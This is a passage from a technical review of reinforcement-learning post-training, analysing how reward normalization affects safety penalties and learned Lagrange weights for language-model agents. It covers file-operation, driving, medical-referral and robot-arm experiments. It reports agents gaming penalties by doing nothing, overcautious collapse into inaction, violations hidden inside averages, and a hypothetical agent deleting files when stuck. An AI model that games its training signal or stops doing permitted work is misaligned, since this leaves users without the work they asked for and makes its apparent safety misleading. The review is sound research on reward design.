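|---|---|
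| Credit for any valid step | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| Credit for progress toward the goal | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| Credit for progress, paid only if the proof succeeds | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| Penalty for errors plus credit for progress | Collapsed in two, reached full success in one |
| Penalty for errors alone | Collapsed in all three |

A model that attempts nothing makes no errors, and the penalty on its own drove success to essentially zero. If the normalization divides by the group's standard deviation, no choice of the penalty weight λ could have prevented this, because λ cancels when the penalty is the only part of the reward that varies within the group.

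Even when safety penalties are normalized separately from the outcome reward, they can slow an agent's progress on its task or lead it to stop making risky calls altogether. In an airline customer-service benchmark, Li and Shi used separate normalization with general rules of good procedure, such as confirming before making a call that changes something. Within a few iterations, the agent had stopped making risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's actual policy avoided this collapse but didn't improve on training with the outcome reward alone. With one set of rules, which forbade changes to basic-economy bookings and the use of payment methods missing from the customer's profile, the average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 over 20 iterations, compared with a rise from 0.09 to 0.50 without any rules.

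From these results Li and Shi draw four design rules.

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes complies early in training, and choose targets that it cannot easily game.

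A worked example supports the third rule. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one deletes a directory without checking it, one checks first, and six do nothing. For simplicity, each attempt is scored as a whole. With only a penalty for the violation, the violator's normalized advantage is −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so training reinforces doing nothing as much as checking. Adding an equally large credit for checking changes the advantages to −2 for the violator, +2 for the attempt that checked, and 0 for the idle ones, so training favors compliance over inactivity. In the Lean experiment, though, the credit rescued only one run in three.

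The evidence for the fourth rule comes from a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt contained the access rule. Every method based on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero, because a credit cannot reinforce an action the agent never takes. A single scripted demonstration raised success on held-out tasks to 100 percent.

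### How much of this came from the normalization

None of Li and Shi's comparisons changes only the normalization. The closest one, on chains of file operations, combined the signals for individual actions into a single score for the whole attempt. The agent then needed twice as many attempts to reach the same success rate. This change removed the separate normalization, but it also spread each penalty and credit over every token in the attempt, so a harmless file read would be penalized along with a deletion. That second effect could easily explain the slowdown.

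The evidence for the other ingredients is clearer. Across five runs on varied held-out tasks, the full method reliably produced agents that were both successful and free of violations, but the penalty without credits and demonstrations did not. On the file chains, removing the credit left more updates empty and lowered the final success rate. Phasing out the extra signals once the agent complied also helped keep the final success rate from falling, because continued pressure led to overcautious, bloated attempts.

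Joint normalization might have reduced violations on TerminalBench too. At a success rate of 10 percent, about 43 percent of groups of eight would contain no success if attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, and more if difficulty varied. In those groups, joint normalization applies the penalty at full strength whatever its weight λ. Separate normalization should let λ still matter there, but Li and Shi did not vary λ to test this.

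### Failed runs on a search agent

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four unsuccessful attempts to train it with separately normalized rewards. Verma calls the method GDPO but distinguishes it from Liu and colleagues' algorithm of the same name. None of the agent's five rewards was a safety cost. One was for matching the reference answer, one was for grounding its answer in what it had retrieved, and three discouraged expensive, redundant or excessive searching.

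The run that normalized all five rewards separately failed. A run with rewards for search strategy crashed or became unstable, and a gated version of it ran out of memory around step 213, before the model had learned anything. In the last variant, the model had also learned nothing by about step 250. The model kept learning under Verma's existing method, which gave the other rewards only when the answer was correct and then normalized the total.

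Verma attributes the dilution mentioned earlier to correlated rewards, whose separately normalized advantages partly cancelled. But rewards that rise together reinforce each other when summed. The advantages cancel when a reward opposes correctness, as a penalty for searching does if thorough searches find better answers.

Suppose correctness and grounding have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and −0.5 with each of three frugality rewards, which have a correlation of 0.5 among themselves. With equal weights, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of exactly zero between correctness and the advantage, and 0.58 between each frugality reward and the advantage, because the three frugality rewards outweigh the two quality rewards. Separate normalization puts every reward on the same scale, so a designer who splits one safety rule into three separately normalized penalties also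 triples its influence unless the weights are reduced to match.

These runs are weak evidence against separate normalization in general. Verma gives no accuracy figures for them, and the successful method also included a mechanism that kept the model from settling too early on a narrow set of responses. Verma acknowledges that the comparisons were noisy. On one question set, the successful method's best accuracy was 66.7 percent, measured on about 36 questions, but later measurements on 500 questions gave 44.0 and 55.6 percent.

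In the failed runs, the number of turns the agent took per question rose sharply about 15 steps before its reward fell. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning sign, as a rule of thumb.

Other developers have used Liu and colleagues' version for similar work. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent that issues several queries at once. *AgentDoG 1.5* also uses it, but rewards the model for its judgments about other agents' safety, not for acting safely itself. These uses show that separate normalization is practical in such systems, but not that it works better than joint normalization.

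### A safety cost kept out of the sum

One comparison with GDPO does involve both an agent and safety failures. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to care for a simulated dementia patient through conversation. A judge flagged a conversation if the caregiver endorsed, initiated or permitted something unsafe, or coerced a patient who then became more upset. Song and colleagues argue that no amount of progress on the care task should make up for such a failure.

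When rewards are normalized separately, good scores on the other rewards can outweigh the safety penalty. If half the conversations in a group contain a violation, the safety term lowers a violating conversation's advantage by only λ, the safety weight. Song and colleagues therefore ignore a violating conversation's other rewards and set its advantage to −λ. Conversations without violations keep an advantage based on how they rank within the group.

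The paper's claim that every violating conversation then ranks below every clean one is true only if λ is large enough. A clean conversation's advantage is the sum of five ranks between −1 and +1, so it can fall as low as −5. With λ at 1, training would discourage the worst clean conversations more strongly than the violating ones. The rule still works when every conversation in a group violates, whereas GRPO and GDPO provide no safety signal in that case. However, a single false alarm from the judge removes all credit for what the conversation did well.

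Song and colleagues report that their method outperformed both GRPO and GDPO after training on the same data. The method treats safety as a veto, but it also replaces standard deviations with ranks and adds rewards for each turn based on changes in the patient's distress and resistance, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the veto.

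## Setting a target violation rate and learning the weight

All the methods so far leave the designer to choose λ. A designer who can't say how much success one violation is worth may still know how often violations are tolerable. The target-rate method starts from that number. The designer sets a limit d on the violation rate, and training raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. With p and q as the long-run rates of success and violation, the problem is to

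maximize p, subject to q ≤ d

The usual way to solve it is to look for a balance point of

L = p − λ(q − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training changes the agent to raise L and changes λ to lower it. For λ, this means moving in the direction of the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(q̂ − d))

Here q̂ is the violation rate in the latest batch and η is a step size. Researchers call λ in this role a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the limit is 1 percent and η is 0.05. If 16 of a batch's 64 rollouts contain a violation, q̂ is 0.25 and λ rises by 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, to 0.512. A batch without violations lowers λ by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so it takes 24 such batches to reverse that increase. With a strict limit, λ can therefore stay high long after the agent has improved.

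The limit d affects the agent only through the weight λ. The term λd is the same for every rollout in a group, so subtracting the group mean removes it.

### Limits the agent can and cannot meet

In the earlier example, a careful method succeeds in 30 percent of rollouts without violations, and a shortcut succeeds in 90 percent but always violates. An agent that maximized its score would always take the shortcut if the fixed weight were below 0.6, and never if it were above. With a violation limit of 5 percent, λ rises when the agent takes the shortcut in more than 5 percent of rollouts and falls when it takes it in fewer. It balances at 0.6, where the agent takes the shortcut in 5 percent of rollouts and succeeds in 33 percent. No fixed weight can select that mixture, because at exactly 0.6 every mixture scores the same. The designer also doesn't have to work out the break-even weight. For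 the cleanup script that destroys work in one run out of ten, the same rule would raise λ to 6.

The inaction trap returns if the limit is too strict. The honest agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time and accidentally violates 5 percent of the time meets a limit of 5 percent, so λ does not rise. Under a limit of 1 percent, λ rises to 6, where attempting a task scores no better than doing nothing. The agent can then comply only by attempting one task in five, which cuts its success rate to 6 percent. Under a limit of zero, λ rises indefinitely and the agent stops attempting tasks. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose limits an agent can meet, and that one unreachable limit can stall progress on all the others.

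False alarms can also do more harm than with a fixed weight. If the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of clean rollouts and the limit is 1 percent, even an agent that commits no violations appears to exceed the limit. λ then keeps rising until the agent avoids whatever triggers the alarms or stops acting.

Finally, the limit applies to an average, so an agent with a 1 percent limit could meet it while breaking a rule in every attempt at one task in a hundred. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent can also break a rule at particular steps while its total cost stays within the limit.

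### Why normalization matters more here

The update rule works only if raising λ strengthens the penalty for violations and lowering λ weakens it. Under joint normalization, this fails in same-outcome groups, where the penalty for a violation is 1/σ_C at any positive λ. If violations fall below the limit, λ shrinks, but the penalty in these groups stays at full strength until λ reaches zero, when it disappears.

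*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same failure in a method that scales 0/1 rewards by a different factor for each prompt. The factor cancels if it is applied before GRPO's normalization, but not if it is applied afterwards or if training only subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

Girgis and colleagues derive how the update responds to λ in general. Take a fixed group of rollouts with a weight λ_R on the task reward and a weight λ_k on each cost C_k. Under joint normalization the update is g = D/σ_S, where D = λ_R N_R − Σ λ_k N_k is the update that mean-centring alone would give. A small increase in λ_k changes g at the rate

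∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + (D/σ_S³) · Cov(S, C_k)

The first term is the extra push against violation k that the update rule relies on. The second term arises because λ_k also changes σ_S, which rescales the whole update, including the task reward and every other penalty. Under separate normalization, the rate is −N_k/σ_k for every λ, where σ_k is the standard deviation of C_k.

In an all-fail group with one cost, the first term is −N_C/(λσ_C) and the second is +N_C/(λσ_C). They cancel, as derived earlier.

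The second term can also do harm in mixed groups. In the group of eight with four successes, one of them violating, a violation lowers advantage the most when λ is 4, as calculated earlier. Suppose λ is 10 and too many violations push it to 11. The drop in advantage from a violation shrinks from 3.17 to 3.16, and the gap in advantage between a clean success and a clean failure falls from 0.32 to 0.29. The update favors safety more relative to the task, but only because the task reward has less influence.

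Their theorem adds one more step because their weights always sum to 1. Each weight is e raised to an adjustable number z_k, divided by the sum of all such terms, and training adjusts the z's. The update responds to z_k at the rate

∂g/∂z_k = λ_k · ( ∂g/∂λ_k − Σⱼ λⱼ ∂g/∂λⱼ )

The sum runs over the task reward and all the costs. Under joint normalization it is zero, because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves g unchanged. The coupling between components therefore comes entirely from σ_S, although Girgis and colleagues count this competition between weights as a second source. Under separate normalization the sum equals g, so raising z_k strengthens one penalty and weakens the existing update in proportion.

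Under joint normalization, a penalty's effective weight, described earlier as λ_kσ_k/σ_S for component k, can vary widely between groups. With the task reward's weight at 1 and λ at 0.01, the penalty's effective weight is 0.007 in the group with four successes and one violation. In a group with no successes and one violation, it is 1, about 150 times as large.

### Lava on a grid

Girgis and colleagues first tested their method, Constrained GRPO, on an agent controlled by a small network that had to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent received a penalty for stepping on lava, which covered a fifth of the tiles, and another when its battery fell below 10 percent. The battery drained as the agent moved and recharged when it stood still.

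In one test with fixed weights, joint normalization brought lava visits close to their minimum at a lava weight of 0.01, the smallest nonzero weight tried. Larger weights and a second penalty for low battery changed little. Under separate normalization, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

In another test, the weights were learned during training, with 1 percent limits on the violation rates for lava and low battery. Over five runs with joint normalization, both rates fell almost to zero early and stayed there, although the learned weights were small. With separate normalization, both rates rose toward their limits, and training was more stable.

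The penalty weight cancels out in groups where every attempt fails, which probably explains much of this. An untrained agent seldom finds the goal, so even a tiny lava weight acts at full strength in most groups. The jointly normalized agent stayed below the safety limits, which was a problem only because it reached the goal less often than those limits allowed.

### Driving

In the second experiment, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned four seconds of driving on the NAVSIM benchmark. The benchmark's score is an average of progress, comfort and similar measures, multiplied by pass-or-fail checks such as avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area, so one failed check makes the score zero. Constrained GRPO used the average as the task reward and allowed a failure rate of 1 percent on each of three checks.

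The comparison included PPO-Lagrangian, which learns the weights in the same way but estimates advantages with a value model. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts in a poor position and has to correct it. The last three columns are for stage 1.

| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
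| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the multiplied score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Hand-tuned weights, joint | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Hand-tuned weights, separate | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 |
| Learned weights, joint | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
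| Learned weights, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

Learning the weights mattered more than the choice of normalization. Learning them instead of hand-tuning them raised the stage 1 score by 0.28 under joint normalization and by 0.15 under separate normalization. Switching from joint to separate normalization added 0.16 with hand-tuned weights but only 0.03 with learned ones, though it added 0.08 in stage 2. The table has one score per method, so the 0.03 difference could be due to chance.

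The training curves are better evidence against joint normalization. In the jointly normalized run, the weight on staying on the drivable area approached its maximum of 1, yet compliance never reached 99 percent. Progress kept rising even though the task reward's weight was close to zero. This is probably because only the task reward varies when every plan in a group passes the checks, and joint normalization then cancels its weight, restoring the reward to full strength. With separate normalization, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps while progress fell. When collisions later increased, the collision weight rose sharply in response.

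Training with GRPO on the multiplied score, a gated reward, produced a model that scored lower than the one it started from. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost signal, because a plan that fails one check scores no better than a plan that fails all of them. The gated reward was also the test score, so a mismatch between the training objective and the test does not explain the drop.

PPO-Lagrangian performed better in stage 2 and had fewer collisions in both stages, but it made slower progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter model. No method met its limits on the test scenes. With learned weights and separate normalization, 4.3 percent of stage 1 plans caused a collision and 7.2 percent left the drivable area, against a limit of 1 percent.

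### Correctness as the constraint

Girgis and colleagues made short answers the main reward on the GSM8K mathematics problems and set minimum rates for correct answers, proper format and whole-number results. The table gives test accuracy and average answer length in tokens for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
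| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Learned weights, joint | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Learned weights, separate | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |
| Required accuracy in training | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Learned weights with separate normalization had the highest accuracy at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, 7 billion parameters, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate but produced longer answers. GDPO's lower accuracy is weak evidence about its normalization, because GDPO had no accuracy target. Its answers at the largest size were half as long, and a smaller weight on length might have closed the accuracy gap.

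Constrained GRPO met its targets on the training problems but missed the accuracy target on the test problems by 4 to 10 percentage points. A limit on violations could likewise be exceeded on new tasks, because training measures the violation rate only on the training tasks.

### Can accuracy still pay for harm?

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Constrained GRPO to a language-model agent acting as a general practitioner. The benchmark has 2,428 cases based on real consultations. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests, then either diagnoses and treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. Chen and colleagues argue that an additive penalty is dangerous in this setting because enough reward for accuracy can offset the penalty for safety violations. They therefore aim for the best diagnostic performance within safety limits, but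 note that Constrained GRPO does not guarantee that an agent stays within them.

At any given moment, though, a learned weight is still an additive penalty. The agent trains on some form of R − λC, so a large enough gain in R outweighs a violation. If the agent trades violations for accuracy so often that the measured rate stays above d, λ keeps rising until the accuracy gains no longer outweigh the penalty. This happens only if the agent is able to comply and nothing stops λ from rising. Even then, accuracy gains can still outweigh violations while the rate is below d.

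Their own set-up removed most of this difference. The safety limit was zero, so λ could only rise, and they capped it at 6 to keep training stable. Once λ reaches the cap, the method is a fixed penalty with separate normalization. This can happen early. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) reports a control experiment that required 99 percent of runs to meet a constraint. λ approached its cap of 350 within the first 200 of 800 updates and stayed there, while compliance levelled off at 75.4 percent.

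Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods and tuned the reward weights and the cap for each.

| | Untrained | GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Needed referrals missed | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Cost of tests per patient | $445 | $438 | $435 |

The test set has 201 patients who needed a referral, so the difference between 83.6 and 82.1 percent is about three patients. Chen and colleagues present the result as a relative gain that remains far from clinically acceptable, but for missed referrals the gain is within sampling error. Constrained GRPO also had a limit on test costs equivalent to $100 per patient, and the agent's final costs were more than four times that.

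The definition of the safety cost may explain more than the algorithm does. The cost C was 1 for either a missed referral or an unnecessary one. An agent that treated every patient itself would have missed every needed referral, yet it would have been wrong on 41 percent of the test cases, compared with 49 percent for the trained agent. Lowering this cost therefore doesn't necessarily reduce missed referrals. A separate limit for each kind of error would address that, but it wouldn't fix the agent's poor choice of which patients to refer. By the benchmark's definitions, the trained agent referred 18 percent of the patients who needed it and 26 percent of those who didn't. Changing λ can make such an agent refer more or fewer patients, but it doesn't teach the agent which ones to refer unless the rollouts contrast right and wrong referral decisions.

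### Robot arms and the starting weight

*SafeDojo* trained policies to move a robot arm around obstacles. It ran rollouts inside a model that generates video of what would happen next, and a classifier estimated the chance of contact at each step. The safety cost was the average of the 16 highest estimates in a rollout, with a limit of 0.2. Training used separate normalization and a learned λ with a step size of 0.05.

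On the obstacle layouts used in training, the policies completed 53.25 percent of simulated tasks without a collision. The best competing method, SafeVLA, which also treats safety as a constraint, completed 45.00 percent. On new layouts, the two were nearly equal, at 49.62 and 49.50 percent. On real robots, the policies completed 70 percent and SafeVLA 36 percent, with ten trials for each of five tasks.

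Little of this seems to come from learning λ. On one simulated task, the starting value of λ mattered far more than whether it adapted during training. Holding λ at 0.3 gave 68 percent task success and 46 percent safe success, while letting it adapt from 0.3 gave 60 and 48 percent.

| Starting λ | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
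| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and with these settings λ can fall by at most 0.01 per update. A run that starts at 0.6 is therefore still above 0.4 after 20 updates. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which applies the same method to reconstructing impaired speech, increases the step size while a shortfall persists, so λ rises faster but does not fall faster.

The selected policy also had an average predicted cost of 0.101, half the limit. Because the cost was so far below the limit, the update rule was lowering λ, and given enough time it would have kept reducing the penalty until violations returned. These policies were safe because of the size of the penalty, which the designers had in effect set by choosing λ's starting value.

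### Learned weights against fixed penalties

The case for learning λ is stronger when an agent must meet several limits at once. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed weights cannot adjust when a different limit becomes at risk of being violated, and that retuning them often fixes one violation but causes another. They searched for better system prompts without changing the agent's parameters, and set limits on behavior such as excessive tool use and unnecessary requests for human help. A version of their method met every limit in all six combinations of three customer-service domains and two models, while each fixed-weight method did so in at most one.

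One version used GRPO to train the model that rewrites the prompts, and normalized the combined score jointly. It still found a prompt that met every limit in each domain. Joint normalization is probably less harmful in this setting because a prompt's score averages over many tasks, so two prompts rarely tie exactly on task success.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents and compared learned penalties with fixed ones. A violation meant exceeding a stated budget of steps, tool calls or tokens, so the comparison tests whether agents obey a limit, not whether they avoid harm. The researchers learned a separate penalty weight λ for each budget size, because under a single limit pooled across budgets, an agent could exceed small budgets and compensate by staying well under large ones. A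 safety designer could likewise learn separate weights for easy and hard tasks. Lamb and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards within a group, so λ could not cancel out.

The table shows how far, on average, each reward falls below the best one at each budget, in percentage points of success within budget. It covers eight experiments with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters.

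| Reward | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|
| Learned penalty for overspending, at most 1 | 7.46 |
| Fixed reward of −1 for any overspending | 6.00 |
| Gate: overspending earns 0 | 3.33 |
| Learned penalty plus a penalty that grows with the excess | 2.92 |

The learned penalty on its own did worse than both fixed rules. The measure favours the gate, because the gate rewards exactly the outcome counted in the table. The learned penalty's cap of 1 also held it back, since a success that went over budget could never score below a failure that stayed within it. The fixed reward of −1 generally produced the highest share of rollouts within budget. Each setting used a single random seed, but these are the most direct comparisons available for language-model agents, and they show no general advantage to learning λ. The learned penalty was competitive only when Lamb and colleagues combined it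 with information about the size of each violation.

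## Other ways to keep the penalty's weight stable

A learned weight λ goes through the same normalization as a fixed one. Besides normalizing reward and penalty separately, a designer can change the divisor, discard the groups in which λ cancels, rescale the penalty before normalization, or train a separate policy for each reward. These options can be compared by the gap in advantage between a violating attempt and a clean one with the same task result, using two groups of eight attempts from earlier sections. In the mixed group, four attempts succeed and one of those four violates, while in the all-fail group, every attempt fails and one violates. Under GRPO, cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the gap from 1.08 to 0.10 in the mixed group but leaves it at 3.02 in the all-fail group.

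### Subtracting the mean and stopping there

Dr. GRPO sets the advantage to S minus the group mean. The penalty for a violation is then exactly λ in every group (0.5 or 0.05 in this example), and one violation cancels λ successes both within and across tasks. Dr. GRPO adds up the same unscaled quantities as the designer's formula, so it would weaken the harmful habit that GRPO strengthened in the earlier example of a hard and a medium task.

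*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also removed the division by each attempt's length. In the original GRPO, this division weakens the penalty on each token as a violating attempt gets longer. With the same advantage, a destructive command in a 4,000-token attempt gets a quarter of the weight in the update that it would get in a 1,000-token attempt. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead.

The penalty's weight is stable, but groups whose rewards vary little now produce only small updates. At λ = 0.05, the advantages in the all-fail group are −0.044 for the violator and +0.006 for the rest, compared with about ±0.5 in the mixed group. A small λ is meant to have this effect, but the model may then fail to learn the lightly weighted rule, as in the tool-calling runs that ended with 0 percent correct format.

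Reward scales also matter again, because multiplying both the task reward and λ by 10 makes mean-centred advantages ten times larger. One fix is to multiply every centred reward by the same constant, which doesn't change how success is weighed against violations. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a factor of 6. Its rewards were finely graded, and training improved faster and reached a higher peak than with division by the group's standard deviation. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies small differences in reward, as in the earlier example of a graded safety judge. Some of the gain may come from the factor of 6, which changes the size of the updates.

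Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, divide by the group's standard deviation for language models but mostly use mean-centring alone for simulated control tasks, where the spread of graded rewards can differ between groups by orders of magnitude. A task reward with a small penalty resembles the graded case because its spread also differs widely between groups. At λ = 0.05, σ_S is 0.49 in the mixed group and 0.017 in the all-fail group, about a thirtyfold difference.

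### The case for dividing

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size. Their argument concerns a single reward that is either 0 or 1.

1. A gradient step is safe only if the gradient doesn't change much along the way. How fast it changes is the curvature, and a standard choice of step size is 1 divided by the curvature.
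2. In a simplified model of the policy, the curvature of a task's success rate near the current parameters is at most a constant times σ_R.
3. Dividing a task's gradient by σ_R therefore gives it a larger step where the curvature is low and a smaller one where it is high.

GRPO has a provably better convergence guarantee than mean-centring alone whenever 2.5 times the average σ_R, taken over tasks and training steps, is below 1. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this quantity fell to 0.47. A better guarantee is only a tighter upper bound, so it does not prove that training is faster.

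The experiments partly support the defence. On grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each group's standard deviation beat both mean-centring and a batch-wide divisor. By iteration 300 it led mean-centring by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the lead later narrowed. With the 7-billion-parameter model, which had largely solved its training set, the three rules finished within one standard deviation of each other across three seeds. Ge and colleagues expected this because the remaining unsolved problems were too similar for different step sizes to help.

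This argument reaches its limit in groups where every attempt fails and only the penalty varies. The penalty's gradient and curvature are both proportional to λ, so a step size matched to the curvature cancels λ. This would be harmless if each task had its own parameters, because on a task the agent cannot solve there is no success to lose, and any positive λ favours zero violations. But a language model shares its parameters across tasks, so the penalty on an unsolvable task also changes behaviour on solvable ones. The proof for GRPO excludes this by assuming that gradients from different tasks are orthogonal. Ge and colleagues measured these gradients and found that they were nearly orthogonal at first but grew more coupled during training. In the household tasks of *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, removing the division prevented the collapse. With the division in place, the only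 schedule that avoided the collapse withdrew the extra reward early, while the agent was still improving, which a designer can't do with a safety penalty that has to last.

Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, whose guarantee doesn't need orthogonal gradients. It still divides by the standard deviation of each task's rewards, but it selects each task with a probability proportional to that standard deviation, which cancels the divisor on average. They tested it only with correctness rewards. If a trainer used σ_S for the selection, the method would also restore the penalty's weight to λ on average. At λ = 0.05, it would select a task like the all-fail group a thirtieth as often as one like the mixed group, offsetting a penalty weight that is thirty times as high in the all-fail group. The method needs a running estimate of σ_S for every task, which is noisy when violations are rare.

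### One divisor for the whole batch

Dividing all scores by one batch-wide number puts every task on the same scale, and the designer doesn't have to choose that scale. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) subtract the group mean and then divide by σ_B, the standard deviation of the centred scores across the whole batch. They argue that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the result, because it is calculated from the same few rewards that it divides. Over a thousand or more attempts, σ_B is nearly constant.

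The normalized penalty for a violation is then λ/σ_B in every group of the batch, and one violation cancels λ successes anywhere in the batch. This penalty still varies from batch to batch, as the table shows for batches that contain only the two example groups.

| Mixed groups out of 100 | Price at λ = 0.5 | Price at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 0.32 |
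| 0 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

In the last row, λ cancels again, as it does under GDPO's batch-wide step. This rarely happens in a batch that covers hundreds of tasks, unless the agent fails at nearly everything early in training. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that using a single divisor doesn't change which policy is best for a batch, but divisors that vary between tasks break the paper's convergence guarantee.

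A simpler version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean instead of the group mean. The penalty's effective weight is still uniform, at 1.17 for λ = 0.5 in the half-and-half batch, but the advantages now also depend on task difficulty. The violating success gets +0.73, up from +0.18 with the group mean, and every clean attempt in the all-fail group gets −0.44. The average update remains correct but is noisier. The dependence on difficulty probably explains a contrary result in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), where batch normalization had almost no training effect because the difficulty of each query dominated the advantages. Mean-centring within groups worked best there, but only after an extra rescaling step kept the many irrelevant documents from dominating training. Hu and colleagues themselves recommend the group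 mean for agents that call tools over several turns.

They tested that version on a 7-billion-parameter agent that solves mathematics problems with Python. The agent averaged 24.1 percent accuracy, compared with 22.6 percent under GRPO and 21.9 percent under PPO. The method also used a different penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the divisor may not account for the whole difference. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) likewise found that a group mean was more robust when paired with a batch-wide standard deviation than with a group standard deviation.

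Other comparisons found little difference. *Magistral* (2025) reports no significant difference between dividing by group, dividing by minibatch and not dividing, and uses the minibatch to avoid the difficulty bias. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that the three rules performed similarly. It adopted the batch-wide divisor as marginally better, then confirmed the choice in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. It estimated a margin of error of ±0.02 on final performance from three repeats of its final recipe, and most of the variants it tried reached similar final performance.

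These near-ties are weak evidence about a safety penalty. With a correctness reward alone, groups whose answers all have the same outcome contribute nothing under any of the three rules, and σ_R varies only modestly across mixed groups. The problem with λ arises in the groups that such tests leave out. Hu and colleagues cite a more relevant study, DLER, which limited answer length by cutting off long answers. Accuracy declined with group-wise normalization and stayed stable with batch-wide normalization.

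PPO, which needs no groups, can also use a single divisor for the whole batch. Wei and colleagues normalized PPO's advantages over each batch and compared it with GRPO on long command-line tasks, which resemble the repair job. GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 attempts per batch, the largest size they tried. They trained each setting only once. PPO also requires a second model.

### Discarding groups by task outcome

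A trainer can also keep the divisor and remove the groups in which λ cancels. *DAPO* (2025) drops every task on which all attempts are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling new tasks until the batch is full. In a mixed group, the penalty's effective weight is still 1.08, or 0.10 after λ is cut tenfold. In the earlier batch with 50 groups of each kind, only the mixed groups now produce updates, so the same cut lowers the sum of the effective weights from 54 to 5, about 90 percent, compared with 24 percent under plain GRPO. This filter also prevented the collapse in the experiments on answer length.

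The filter also removes groups that could teach the agent to behave safely. It discards about two thirds of groups of eight when the success rate is 5 percent, and 92 percent of them when it is 99 percent. An agent that deletes files mainly when it is stuck would therefore escape the penalty on the tasks where it misbehaves most. On easy tasks, the agent has plenty of clean successes to imitate, so the discarded groups could have taught it to avoid violations while giving up little task reward.

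*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a side effect of filtering on hard tasks: it amplifies the push against wrong answers much more than the push toward right ones. When 5 percent of attempts succeed, a failed attempt has a 70 percent chance of being in a group of eight that all failed, which gives it a task advantage of zero. Once the filter removes those groups, the average push against the remaining failures is 3.3 times as strong. The push toward a success barely changes, because a success is almost always in a mixed group already. Training therefore also discourages clean failures more.

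Refilling the batch also requires extra attempts. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight on the Big-Math problems have identical outcomes, so a trainer would generate about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. The example settings in the DAPO *Recipe*, in the documentation of the nano-verl training library, sample 1,536 tasks at a time to fill a batch of 512. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* avoids the extra attempts by training on whatever groups remain. It also permanently removes any task with a pass rate of 0.9 or more, which improved final performance but would end safety training on the tasks the agent does best.

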